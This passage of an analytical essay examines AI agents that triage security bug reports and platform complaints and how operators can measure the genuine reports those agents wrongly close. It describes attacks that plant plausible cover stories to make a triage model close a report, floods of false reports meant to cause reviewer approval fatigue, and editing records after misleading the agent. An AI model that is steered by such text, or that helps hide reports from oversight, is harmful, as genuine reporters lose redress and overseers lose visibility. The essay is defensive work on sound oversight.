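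A second agent then reads the original report and scores the severity before it sees the first agent's answer, so that the answer can't influence its score. It can agree with the first agent, adjust details or disagree. If it disagrees, the report goes straight to a human engineer with both assessments attached. In Elastic's tests, this review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases.

Separating the reviewer from the first analysis is probably important. Tsegai and colleagues had a model review its own verdicts on security alerts with all its earlier reasoning still in view. One common method of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, mostly by dismissing alerts the model had been about to escalate. In their own system, a separate judge corrected 31 proposed verdicts and made none wrong. They used GPT-4.1, an older model,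 so the exact numbers may not apply to Elastic's. But Elastic's eighth stage is a self-review of this kind, and only the second agent starts afresh.

If the first agent recommends a test, the system starts another temporary machine, installs the Elastic product and follows the researcher's steps. A report of a security flaw may itself contain an attack, so the container that runs those steps has no internet access, and the machine shuts down within 30 minutes. That machine also has no access to Elastic's archive of reports, and the machine that reads the report never runs outside code.

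Neither agent can contact the researcher, change the report's status or open a task for developers. Separate software copies the result into an internal comment on HackerOne, and an engineer decides what to do. Elastic writes that it isn't comfortable with an AI closing these reports autonomously, a step the developers of Next.js have taken.

A typical report costs about $2 to process. Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15, and a test, if there is one, costs $0.80 to $4.90. The first agent rejects roughly 70% of reports.

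### What 85% agreement leaves open

On 764 past reports with known outcomes, Elastic's system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. This is useful, but it doesn't show how many genuine reports the system would reject, because it counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances together. If people had rejected 80% of the reports, a program that rejected every report would agree with them 80% of the time.

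Elastic also gives results for a sample of 300 reports that it used to tune the rules. After five rounds, accuracy was 84% and precision was 68%, meaning that people had accepted 68% of the reports the AI would have accepted. The table shows two samples that would each produce these figures.

| | If 60 of the 300 were genuine | If 90 of the 300 were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports accepted | 23 | 79 |
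| Genuine reports rejected | 37 | 11 |
| Other reports wrongly accepted | 11 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Precision | 68% | 68% |
| Share of genuine reports rejected | 62% | 12% |

In the first sample, the system would reject most genuine reports, and in the second, about one in eight. To show which is closer to the truth, Elastic would need to publish the share of genuine reports that the AI recommended rejecting.

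Elastic also writes that the agent handles most of the volume while the remaining 15%, the ambiguous cases, go straight to experts. But Elastic knows which 15% the AI got wrong only because it already had the human decisions. A new report has no human decision yet, so nobody knows in advance whether it belongs to the 15%. The second agent's disagreements help find these cases, but both agents can make the same mistake. How well a system flags its own errors can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to check 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

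### Checks that guard mainly against believing too much

Most of Elastic's checks look for reports that the AI has taken too seriously. The second agent looks for inflated severity scores, unrealistic attackers and wording borrowed from the researcher. This is understandable, since most reports turn out to be invalid, and in over 30% of analyses early versions of the system adopted the researcher's language without checking it. But no comparable check looks for serious problems that a researcher has understated or explained badly.

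The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report. Some types have rates below 10%, others above 50%. When the rate is low, the AI requires stronger evidence and a recommendation to accept gets extra scrutiny, but the report isn't automatically rejected. Elastic found that adding these rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

Using past rates this way is statistically sound if the rates are right. Suppose a researcher supplies evidence that is ten times as likely to accompany a genuine report as a false one. If half of all reports of that type are genuine, this report is about 91% likely to be genuine. If only one in 20 is genuine, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the evidence raises them to 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34%. A report with the same evidence would therefore be accepted in the first case and probably rejected in the second.

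Past acceptance rates, like reporter scores, include the operator's own mistakes. If 10% of reports of some type were genuine but staff wrongly rejected half of those, the recorded rate would be 5%, and the AI would be too strict with later reports of that type. Rates can also go out of date. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. It found that the main difficulty with AI-assisted reports is shifting from filtering out unreliable claims to confirming and fixing real defects. The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug, while AI help with the writing made no such difference. This is only a correlation, but an operator that relies on acceptance rates from a year of junk reports may underrate better reports that come later.

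When Elastic ran the AI on its full archive of more than 3,300 reports, the AI rejected too many genuine reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The 300-report sample had contained too few such cases to reveal the problem. Elastic added examples and adjusted its thresholds, but hasn't published how many of these reports the AI now rejects.

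Rejected reports also skip the test, which is the best evidence the system can produce. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to find fault, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that did not exist. One practical test disproved it. Agents can presumably agree just as firmly that a real flaw is harmless, but in Elastic's system nobody would then run the test.

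Elastic could still test a sample of the rejected reports. Even if all 1,390 reports had entered the system and it had rejected 70% of them, testing every tenth rejection would have cost less than $500 for the half-year. If a test reproduced the fault, it would show that the system had wrongly rejected the report. Failure to reproduce it would be inconclusive, since the fault may depend on an unusual setup.

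### Recommendations that reporters don't see

HackerOne's recommendation tool for customers' own security teams suggests an outcome and a priority, and writes an internal explanation and a draft reply to the researcher. Staff can edit or reject any of this, and nothing takes effect until they apply it.

For some types of flaw, the AI also tries to reproduce the problem in an isolated browser. HackerOne says this works only on pages that need no login. If the shop's order page from the earlier example leaks addresses only to signed-in customers, the result will be "inconclusive". Staff should not count that against the report, but in a long queue, a report with a screenshot of a successful attack will look stronger.

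Researchers don't see the AI's recommendation or the reasoning behind it, though they may receive a closing comment that the AI drafted. If the AI has confused two web addresses, the researcher could easily point out the mistake, but is the only person involved who can't see it. Showing researchers everything would help attackers learn which arguments work. A reasonable compromise is to tell researchers the specific fact on which the closure depends, such as "we tested the address ending in /returns", and let them correct it.

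### Whether human approval catches the mistakes

Elastic concludes that because a person reviews every report before any external action, the AI's accuracy affects "efficiency, not safety". This is true only if the person notices when the AI is wrong. Elastic designed its internal comment so that an engineer can approve or override the recommendation in minutes from the comment alone. An engineer who does this checks only the AI's account of the report, which may omit the detail that shows the report is genuine.

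People often follow wrong advice even in their own field. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

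How often people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the written rules to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31% of the errors.

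A wrongful closure usually resembles that last kind of error, because the recommendation is well written and cites a real policy, and the reviewer has to understand the policy to see that it doesn't apply. Suppose an AI recommends closing 20 of 100 genuine reports. A reviewer who catches 82% of these mistakes leaves about 4 wrongful closures, while one who catches 31% leaves about 14. Security engineers would probably do better than 31%, since they know their subject better than Beck's participants knew emissions reporting.

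Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. A triage system has the same effect if approving a closure takes one click and keeping a report open requires a written reason. The operator can reverse this by asking for a reason when someone closes a report instead. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and people who spent longer on the task were no more accurate. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors but also changed more correct answers.

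A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. In another study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt sure of its work while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

Some people defer less than this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an easy identification task. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the study can't show what made the cadets more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that over-reliance appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable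 people are for the result.

None of these experiments tested people who approve closures of bug reports or complaints, so the share of mistakes such reviewers catch remains unknown. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 people who work in security operations, a related job, said they used to worry mostly about false alarms but now worry more about attacks they might miss by relying on a language model.

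*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. People who see many requests for confirmation start to approve them without reading. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose. In a triage system, an attacker could do so by submitting a flood of false reports. These reports wouldn't need to fool anyone, because a tired reviewer who has approved 200 correct recommendations to reject may also approve the 201st, even if it wrongly rejects a legitimate report.

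### Making approval a real decision

The best-supported way to reduce over-reliance on the AI is to have reviewers decide before they see its recommendation, as Elastic's second agent does. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the supporting research. Explanations from the AI are less dependable because they can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link to the exact line in a log is therefore more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

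Requiring people to judge each report before seeing the AI's assessment uses up much of the time the AI saves. At 30 to 60 minutes each, Elastic's 1,390 reports would have taken 700 to 1,400 hours, or roughly one engineer's full working time for the half-year. A company of Elastic's size could spare an engineer for this, but a volunteer project couldn't. A less time-consuming option is to require an independent first judgement only for reports where a wrongful closure would do the most harm, such as a claim that strangers can read customers' data, and for a random selection of the rest.

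Operators can also test their reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person supervising it notices them. In triage, an operator could show reviewers genuine reports with false recommendations to close them. If reviewers approve most of these closures, the human check isn't working. The operator must intercept the approvals before they take effect so that the test doesn't close genuine reports.

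Elastic fixes its triage rules when it builds each machine, so reports can't gradually change them, but it plans to feed engineers' decisions back into the system. If an engineer approves a wrongful rejection without reading the report, the AI would learn to treat that rejection as correct. Elastic could avoid this by training the AI only on cases in which the engineer decided before seeing the AI's decision.

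### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

European law requires human involvement in appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to contest a platform's decision, free of charge, if it removed their post or rejected their notice of illegal content. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these appeals, which the platform can't make solely by automated means. The platform must give its reasons, and reverse the original decision if the appeal contains sufficient grounds.

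Under Article 16, a platform may still use software alone to process a notice and make the first decision on it, as long as it tells the person who sent the notice that it did so. Software can therefore reject a genuine report, and a person becomes involved only if the reporter appeals. The Instagram user whose appeal never ranked high enough for human review would have had a strong objection under Article 20, if the Act covered the case.

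Article 20 also leaves out many people who file reports. Small companies are mostly exempt, and the Act doesn't cover complaints to banks or bug reports to software companies. The right to appeal, like Article 23, may also exclude reports that a post breaks only the platform's own rules.

An appeal's quality depends partly on how well the reporter explains the problem, and AI assistance may not improve that explanation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested different kinds of AI help for people reporting illegal content under the Act. One kind, evaluative AI, is meant to help people weigh the options instead of just giving them an answer. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose the correct legal provision more often, but their written explanations were not reliably better.

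The Act does not specify how closely staff must examine each appeal. A platform could have an employee approve hundreds of AI recommendations an hour and argue that the decisions were not solely automated. Because people often accept wrong advice, appeals handled this way might correct few mistakes. A regulator could test the platform's claim by asking how long staff spent on each appeal, whether they read the original notice, and how often they overruled the AI.

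## Measuring how many genuine reports were closed

To find out how many genuine reports a triage system closed, someone has to reread closed reports or test the system with reports whose correct outcome is already known. An operator can't get this number by counting the reports closed, the hours saved and the appeals received.

### Why accuracy and workload mislead

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are genuine. A system that closes all of them is right about the other 900, so it is 90% accurate even though it closes every genuine report. A second system forwards 90 of the genuine reports and 120 of the others. It is right about 870 reports, so it is only 87% accurate.

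| | Closes everything | Forwards 210 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Reports left for staff to read | 0 | 210 |
| Share of closures that were correct | 90% | 99% |
| Genuine reports closed | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The useless system scores better on the first two rows, which are the ones operators quote most often. Elastic's 85% agreement with past human decisions has the same weakness.

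The problem also appears in tests by Tsegai and colleagues. The best of the five ordinary designs they tested missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, yet their figures imply that it was about 93% accurate and that 92% of the alerts it closed were harmless. Closing every alert would have been 82% accurate. The design that sent the fewest alerts to analysts missed more than half of the attacks.

An operator can also lose a large share of genuine reports even when only a small share of its closures are wrongful. If it closes 10,000 reports and 1% of those closures are wrongful, it has lost 100 genuine reports. That is a tenth of all genuine reports if it forwarded another 900 genuine ones, but half if it forwarded only 100.

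Some published error rates leave out closed reports. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% as an indicator of accuracy. This is the share of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram that Meta later reversed, and Meta cautions that it doesn't reverse every error. If the software ignores a genuine report, there is no action to reverse, so the rate doesn't count it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced on the two platforms in a quarter. That content amounts to hundreds of billions of items, most of which nobody reported, and 0.1% of 100 billion would be 100 million mistakes.

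### The Next.js backlog review

The developers of Next.js have published an unusually detailed account of a large AI-assisted closure effort. Their backlog peaked at 3,109 open reports in January 2025, and a timer that closed inactive reports helped reduce it to 2,244 by August 10, 2026. The timer also closed reports worth keeping, so the developers built an AI agent to investigate each remaining report.

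As Hernanz describes it, the agent starts with a fresh, isolated machine and a copy of the Next.js code. It reads the discussion, then searches for related reports, code changes and documentation. If necessary, it tries to reproduce the bug on the version in the report, the latest stable release and the newest test build. It also looks for evidence against its first conclusion. It then returns a reason for closing the report, a confidence score and a list of sources. The agent doesn't recommend closure just because it failed to reproduce the bug.

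The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and took an average of 30 minutes per report, with up to 200 investigations running at once. It had read-only access outside its own machine, so it couldn't comment on a report, close one or change the project's code. Its results went into a queue for the project's maintainers, who reviewed them and made the decisions. Most reviews consisted of reading the agent's summary and checking the sources it had gathered.

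By September 4, the maintainers had closed 1,462 reports, including some outside this review. The backlog fell to 995, even though 218 new reports arrived. The most common reasons for closing a report were that someone had already fixed the bug (543 reports), that the report was a duplicate (278) and that the software was working as intended (237). The agent could no longer reproduce the bug in 89 cases, and 66 reports concerned unsupported or obsolete features. The remaining 249, about one in six of the closed reports, fall under "other".

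Anyone who disagreed with a closure had 14 days to ask for the report to be reopened and explain why it still mattered. If that person had filed the report or commented on it before the closure, software reopened it automatically. By September 4, only 3 of the 1,462 reports had been reopened. Hernanz concludes that the team got most of the decisions right.

That may well be true, since the agent ran real tests and a person looked at its evidence. But the three reopenings add little support. There would have been about three if the maintainers had made only three mistakes and everyone affected had objected, or if they had wrongly closed 73 reports (5% of the closures) and one affected person in 25 had objected.

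A low rate of objection is plausible here. Many of the reports were old, and the people who filed them may have found a workaround, changed jobs or stopped using Next.js. To object, they had to notice the message, check whether the bug still occurred in a current version and write a reason, all within two weeks in late summer. People who had the same bug but never commented couldn't trigger an automatic reopening.

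The count was also incomplete. The closures took place over 25 days, so on September 4 the 14-day window was still open for every report closed since August 21. A count on September 18 would have covered the full window for every closed report.

Maintainers could have checked this directly by picking 300 of the 1,462 closed reports at random and investigating them without seeing the agent's summary. If none of the 300 reports had been genuine, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about a dozen of all the closures were wrongful. At 30 minutes per report, this would have taken only 150 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

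The question matters more now that the agents close some reports without a maintainer. Every Monday, the first agent investigates up to 100 reports that have been inactive for at least 30 days. If its confidence score is 80 or higher, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the report open. If the second agent also favours closure, it writes the explanation and separate software closes the report. The developers started with a limit of 25 closures a week, or up to 1,300 a year. People can still have these reports reopened, and mistakes now come to light mainly that way, because no maintainer has to read the evidence before they are closed.

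### How often people appeal

Appeals to social media platforms show how much the number of objections depends on the process. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU submitted about 654,000 notices of illegal content, and Meta took no action on roughly 527,000 of them. Over the same period, people who had reported content on legal grounds filed 6,296 complaints about Meta's decisions, or about one for every 84 notices it had rejected. Meta then removed the content in 2,687 of these cases, or 43%.

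Meta says people review all of these notices except duplicates, which receive the original human decision, so the notices don't test automated triage. But they show how little an operator can infer from appeals. If the only mistakes were the ones people successfully contested, Meta wrongly rejected about 0.5% of the 527,000. If the uncontested rejections were wrong as often as the contested ones, it wrongly rejected about 43%, or 225,000. The true figure is probably in between, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the appeals don't show where.

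Complaints are more common when people report a post for breaking Facebook's own rules. In these cases, Meta offers the reporter a second review when it tells them the post will stay up.

| Complaint to Facebook, first half of 2025 | Complaints | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta removed my post | 2,253,559 | 35% |
| Meta left up a post I reported | 1,942,363 | 10% |
| Meta left up an ad or other business content I reported | 306,193 | 0.3% |
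| Meta rejected my report of illegal content | 6,296 | 43% |

A low success rate can mean the first decisions were right or that the second review repeats the mistakes of the first. The 0.3% rate for ads and other business content is low enough to justify an independent check of a few hundred of those complaints.

Tumblr received far fewer appeals from reporters, with 153 in the second half of 2025, according to its owner, Automattic. Of these, 144 were not actually appeals, and Tumblr granted one of the other nine. In the same period, people whose own posts or accounts Tumblr had restricted sent about 8,300 appeals, and 42% succeeded. An operator that looked only at reporters' appeals would conclude that it had made only one mistake in six months.

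*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million internal complaints with a published outcome across the largest platforms in the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of those decisions, but the rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, so the average is a poor guide to any one platform. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 30% for 165 million appeals since the Act took effect. These totals mostly concern posts, accounts and products that platforms had restricted, so they are weak evidence about reports that platforms rejected.

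Platforms can also discourage appeals. The same compilation lists 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, nearly all at YouTube, but only 438 for manifestly unfounded notices. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act covers both kinds of misuse, and platforms used it far more against people who appeal than against people who file false reports. Some of the suspended users may have been abusing the appeals process, but anyone who knows about the suspensions has a reason not to contest a doubtful closure.

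### What outside reviewers find

People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the Act, but very few do. The compilation records 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a published outcome. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

That percentage overstates how often reviewers found a mistake, because a platform can lose by not sending the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts these default rulings separately. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre made 10,285 decisions about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. In 7,378 of them, the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. In the other 2,907, its staff examined the content and disagreed with the platform 59%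 of the time. Counting the defaults as errors would raise the rate to 88%.

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of more than 2,100 cases where someone had reported a post and the platform had left it up. This is the most relevant figure for wrongful closure. The rate was 70% for hate speech, 31% for misinformation and 80% for fraud, though the Centre had decided only 45 fraud cases.

In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report similar results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those it substantively reviewed on legal grounds.

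These percentages can't be taken as the error rate for reports in general, because about half of the Centre's cases about reported posts came from three civil society groups that monitor hate speech, and they presumably selected posts they thought clearly broke the rules. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Still, the results show that platforms rejected well over a thousand reports that a competent outside reviewer would have upheld. digiQ's cases also suggest where to look for more, since most involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed.

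Even a successful dispute may not correct the closure, because platforms don't have to follow the Centre's decisions. The Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

### Reading a random sample of closed reports

An operator doesn't need to wait for objections. It can select closed reports at random and have people judge them again.

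Suppose the operator selects 300 of 10,000 closures at random, and reviewers find no genuine reports among them. There could still be up to about 100 genuine reports among the 10,000. If a share *p* of all the closures were wrongful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. A higher share would make finding none even less likely, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound.

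If reviewers find no genuine reports in a sample of closed reports, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper bound on the share that were genuine. The bound is about 3% for a sample of 100 and 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. If reviewers find 3 genuine reports in a sample of 300, the best estimate is 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 closed reports, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 290 reports.

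The operator should use this estimate and the number of genuine reports it forwarded to calculate the share it closed. If it forwarded 400 and closed an estimated 100, it closed about a fifth of the 500 genuine reports it received. At the top of the interval, the share is 42%.

The calculation works only if every closure can be sampled. An operator that samples only the model's decisions will miss reports closed by timers, duplicate matching or a spam filter. The operator also has to keep the original text and attachments of closed reports long enough for someone to check them.

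The reviewers' accuracy matters as much as the sample size. If they recognise only half of the genuine reports they read, finding none in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. Beck's participants caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply written rules, and at that rate the bound would be more than 3%. Here too, reviewers should judge each report before they see the system's decision. It also helps to mix in some reports that the system forwarded, because reviewers who know they are checking only rejected reports may expect none to be genuine.

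Some reports can't be judged from the text. For example, a tenant's closed complaint doesn't show whether the landlord repaired the boiler. If the sample is only a few hundred reports, the operator can write to the reporters and ask.

### Testing the system with seeded reports

If the system works reasonably well, a random sample of closed reports contains few genuine ones, so reviewers spend most of their time on reports that were correctly closed. The operator can avoid this with seeded reports, which are test reports it writes knowing that they should reach a person. It submits them through the normal form and counts how many do.

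If the system passes on 45 of 50 seeded reports, its estimated loss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The operator would need nearly 400 seeded reports to narrow that interval to about three percentage points either side of 10%.

Seeding measures the share of genuine reports that get through, which is what the operator wants to know. It also tests parts of the process that a sample of closures can't, such as a form that rejects an attachment or an email address that nobody monitors. An outside auditor or a regulator could do it without access to the operator's records.

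Test reports may not resemble real ones. Staff who know the system will tend to write clear, complete reports with the right technical terms. A system that passes on all of those may still close a report from a frightened customer who describes the problem badly. It is better to base the tests on genuine reports that were hard to judge and to send them from accounts with no history. The facts in each report have to be changed because the duplicate checker might correctly close an exact copy.

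The tests should also include reports of the kind an attacker would try to bury. An operator could submit a complaint with a false but plausible reply from the accused party and see whether the system closes it. If the system keeps open 49 of 50 ordinary test complaints but only 20 of 50 that come with a false reply, the average of 69% hides how poorly it handles the second group.

Someone has to intercept each seeded report before staff contact a real company about it or developers start looking for an invented bug. Seeded reports should also stay out of public statistics, reporter scores and the data used to train the model. If the team that runs the system knows which reports are seeded, it may improve how the system handles only those reports.

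### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Reviewers also miss genuine reports, and a method first used to count animals can estimate how many. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to Petersen, who estimated numbers of migrating fish in 1896, and Lincoln, who did the same for waterfowl in 1930. Software engineers have adapted it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed.

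Suppose two people separately read the same 1,000 closed reports. The first finds 40 genuine ones and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore finds half of the first reviewer's 40. If the second reviewer also finds half of all the genuine reports, there are about 60 in total. Together the two find 50 different reports (40 + 30 − 20), so there are about 10 that neither finds.

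total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Chapman's estimate, which corrects for small numbers, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, giving 59.5. The standard formula for its uncertainty, set out in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), gives a 95% interval of about 50 to 70, so the two reviewers may have missed anywhere from none to 20.

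The reports each reviewer picks out also have to be genuine. If the 10 that only the second reviewer picked out were all false alarms, that reviewer found only 20 genuine reports, all of them among the first reviewer's 40. The estimate then falls to 40, with none missed. Someone should settle whether the reports the reviewers disagree on are genuine before doing the calculation.

The more serious problem is that both reviewers may miss the same reports. Suppose there are 100 genuine reports, and a certain model always dismisses 40 of them because they are clumsily worded. An operator uses that model for both reviews. Among the other 60, the first review finds 40 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The formula again gives 60, so the operator believes that it has missed 10 when it has missed 50, and it cannot detect the error from the three counts.

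Experiments suggest that this is a real danger. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while a review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The two reviews by one model also overlapped more. By a rough calculation from Song's averages, the two-reviewer formula would have put the total at about 70 errors for the same-model pair and about 100 for the mixed pair, instead of 150.

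Using a different model for the second review therefore helped, but it did not make the reviews independent. It may have helped mainly because that model was a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A second review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, was no better than a second review by the original model.

The same pattern appears in the security alerts that Tsegai and colleagues tested. Their five designs all used GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If the designs' mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed only about 9 of the same alerts.

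Adding more models gives diminishing returns. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges shared so many errors that a unanimous verdict carried only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading others marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, which especially inflates the scores of models from the same company as the grader. If an operator uses one model to triage reports and a related model to measure the errors, the measured error rate will probably be too low.

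*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows when the method can work. Theodoro replayed the recorded work of AI agents on a system that lost log entries whenever parts of it shut down, then estimated the total number of actions from the surviving logs. A separate, complete record gave the true total, which fell within the 95% interval in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

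This success depended on combining two kinds of evidence. Two of the sources were logs of what the agents did, and the third was the final state of the files and messages they had changed. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. When the loss rate for those actions was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true total only 19% of the time, but it was hardly any wider, so an analyst would have had no warning.

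For triage, this suggests pairing a reader of the closed reports with a source that doesn't depend on reading them, such as refunds, repairs or calls to the reporters. If the operator has to rely on two readers instead, at least one should be a person, and the operator should treat the resulting count as a minimum.

### Why a random sample misses a targeted attacker

The methods described so far measure the system's overall error rate. They are much less likely to detect someone trying to suppress a few particular reports.

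Suppose an attacker has engineered 5 of an operator's 10,000 closures. A random sample of 300 contains 3% of the closures, so it has a 97% chance of missing each of the five. The chance of missing all five is about 86% (0.97⁵), which leaves only about a 14% chance that the sample includes at least one.

| Closures sampled, out of 10,000 | Chance of including at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 300 | 14% |
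| 1,300 | 50% |
| 4,500 | 95% |

Reviewers may not recognise a genuine report even when the sample includes one. If genuine reports were closed because of a cover story that also convinces half of the human reviewers, the chance of detecting one in a sample of 300 falls to about 7%. Reviewers who find a single genuine report may also reasonably treat its closure as an ordinary mistake.

Five wrongful closures in 10,000 is an excellent error rate, and an operator could publish it truthfully even if those five were the only complaints about a dangerous product. Seeded reports won't reveal the attack either, unless they concern the same product or include the same kind of false explanation.

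### Checking the closures that matter most

The operator is more likely to find wrongly closed reports if it samples the most serious ones more heavily. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 closed reports allege serious harm, and these include the five that the attacker got closed. If reviewers read a random 200 of those 400 and a random 100 of the other 9,600, they have a 97% chance of reading at least one of the five, compared with 14% if they drew all 300 at random from the full 10,000.

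Sampling high-stakes reports more heavily makes the estimate for everything else less precise. If a sample of 100 from the other 9,600 closures contains no genuine reports, the upper bound is still 3%, or 288 genuine reports. The operator also has to weight the results before averaging them, because each high-stakes report in the sample represents 2 closures, while each of the others represents 96.

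The choice of high-stakes reports must not depend on anything the attacker can influence. A cover story that leads the model to close a report may also lead it to rate the report as minor, which would remove it from the group that gets extra checks. Safer criteria include the product involved, the reporter's own description of the harm, and whether the report is about the operator itself. Reviewers should select reports at random within each group, so nobody can predict which ones they will read.

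### Comparing closures with later events

Later events can reveal wrongful closures that nobody suspected. When a company confirms a data breach, repairs a fault or refunds a group of customers, it can search its closed reports for earlier warnings. If it confirms 20 serious problems in a year and finds that it had closed earlier reports about 6 of them, it can investigate why it closed each report. It should also note whether another report of the same problem was still open, so it can count lost cases separately, as Canale did.

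This check is especially useful against cover stories. An attacker may convince both the model and a human reviewer that nothing is wrong, but usually can't stop the stolen data from being offered for sale or other customers from running into the same fault. In the Next.js project, a new report of a bug that the agent had classed as "already fixed" would be a similar warning.

The main drawback of this check is that it usually comes after the harm has happened. It also misses problems that never become public, and it can overcount wrongly closed reports. After a breach, a vague report that something "looked odd" may seem like an obvious warning, even though a competent reviewer might have closed it at the time. Reviewers can reduce this hindsight bias by judging the old report alongside several similar ones, without knowing which preceded an incident.

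### Looking for coordination

An attacker who suppresses several reports may leave a pattern across them. The operator can group reports by the person or company they concern and compare closure rates. Suppose the operator normally closes 60% of complaints but has closed 19 of 20 about one landlord. If those complaints were typical, it would close 19 or more of 20 only about once in 1,900 times.

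An operator with complaints about 2,000 landlords should still expect about one such result by chance. The landlord may also be the target of a campaign of false complaints, in which case the closures are correct. An unusual rate is therefore a reason to read those 20 complaints, not evidence that the landlord did anything wrong.

The evidence can also include a burst of comments just before a report closes, nearly identical explanations in several unrelated cases, and accounts that repeatedly appear together. The LiteLLM flood had both repeated wording and accounts from the earlier Trivy flood. But large companies also send standard replies, and people affected by the same fault often find each other and complain on the same day. An attacker who wants to bury only one report may leave no pattern.

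To investigate a single suspicious closure, the operator can rerun the triage with and without the text supplied by the accused party, repeating each version several times because a model's verdict can change between runs. If the model usually closes the report with the text and keeps it open without it, the text likely caused the closure. Someone then needs to check whether the text is true, because a truthful explanation would have the same effect as a deceptive one.

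These measurements require records that many triage systems may not keep. For each closure, the operator needs the exact text the model read, the version of the model and its instructions, the verdict, the time, and the accounts that added anything beforehand. The operator should store these records where neither the triage agent nor the people named in the reports can edit them. Otherwise, an attacker could delete a comment after it had misled the model, leaving only a closed report with a sensible-sounding reason.

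## Reporting channels used for AI safety oversight

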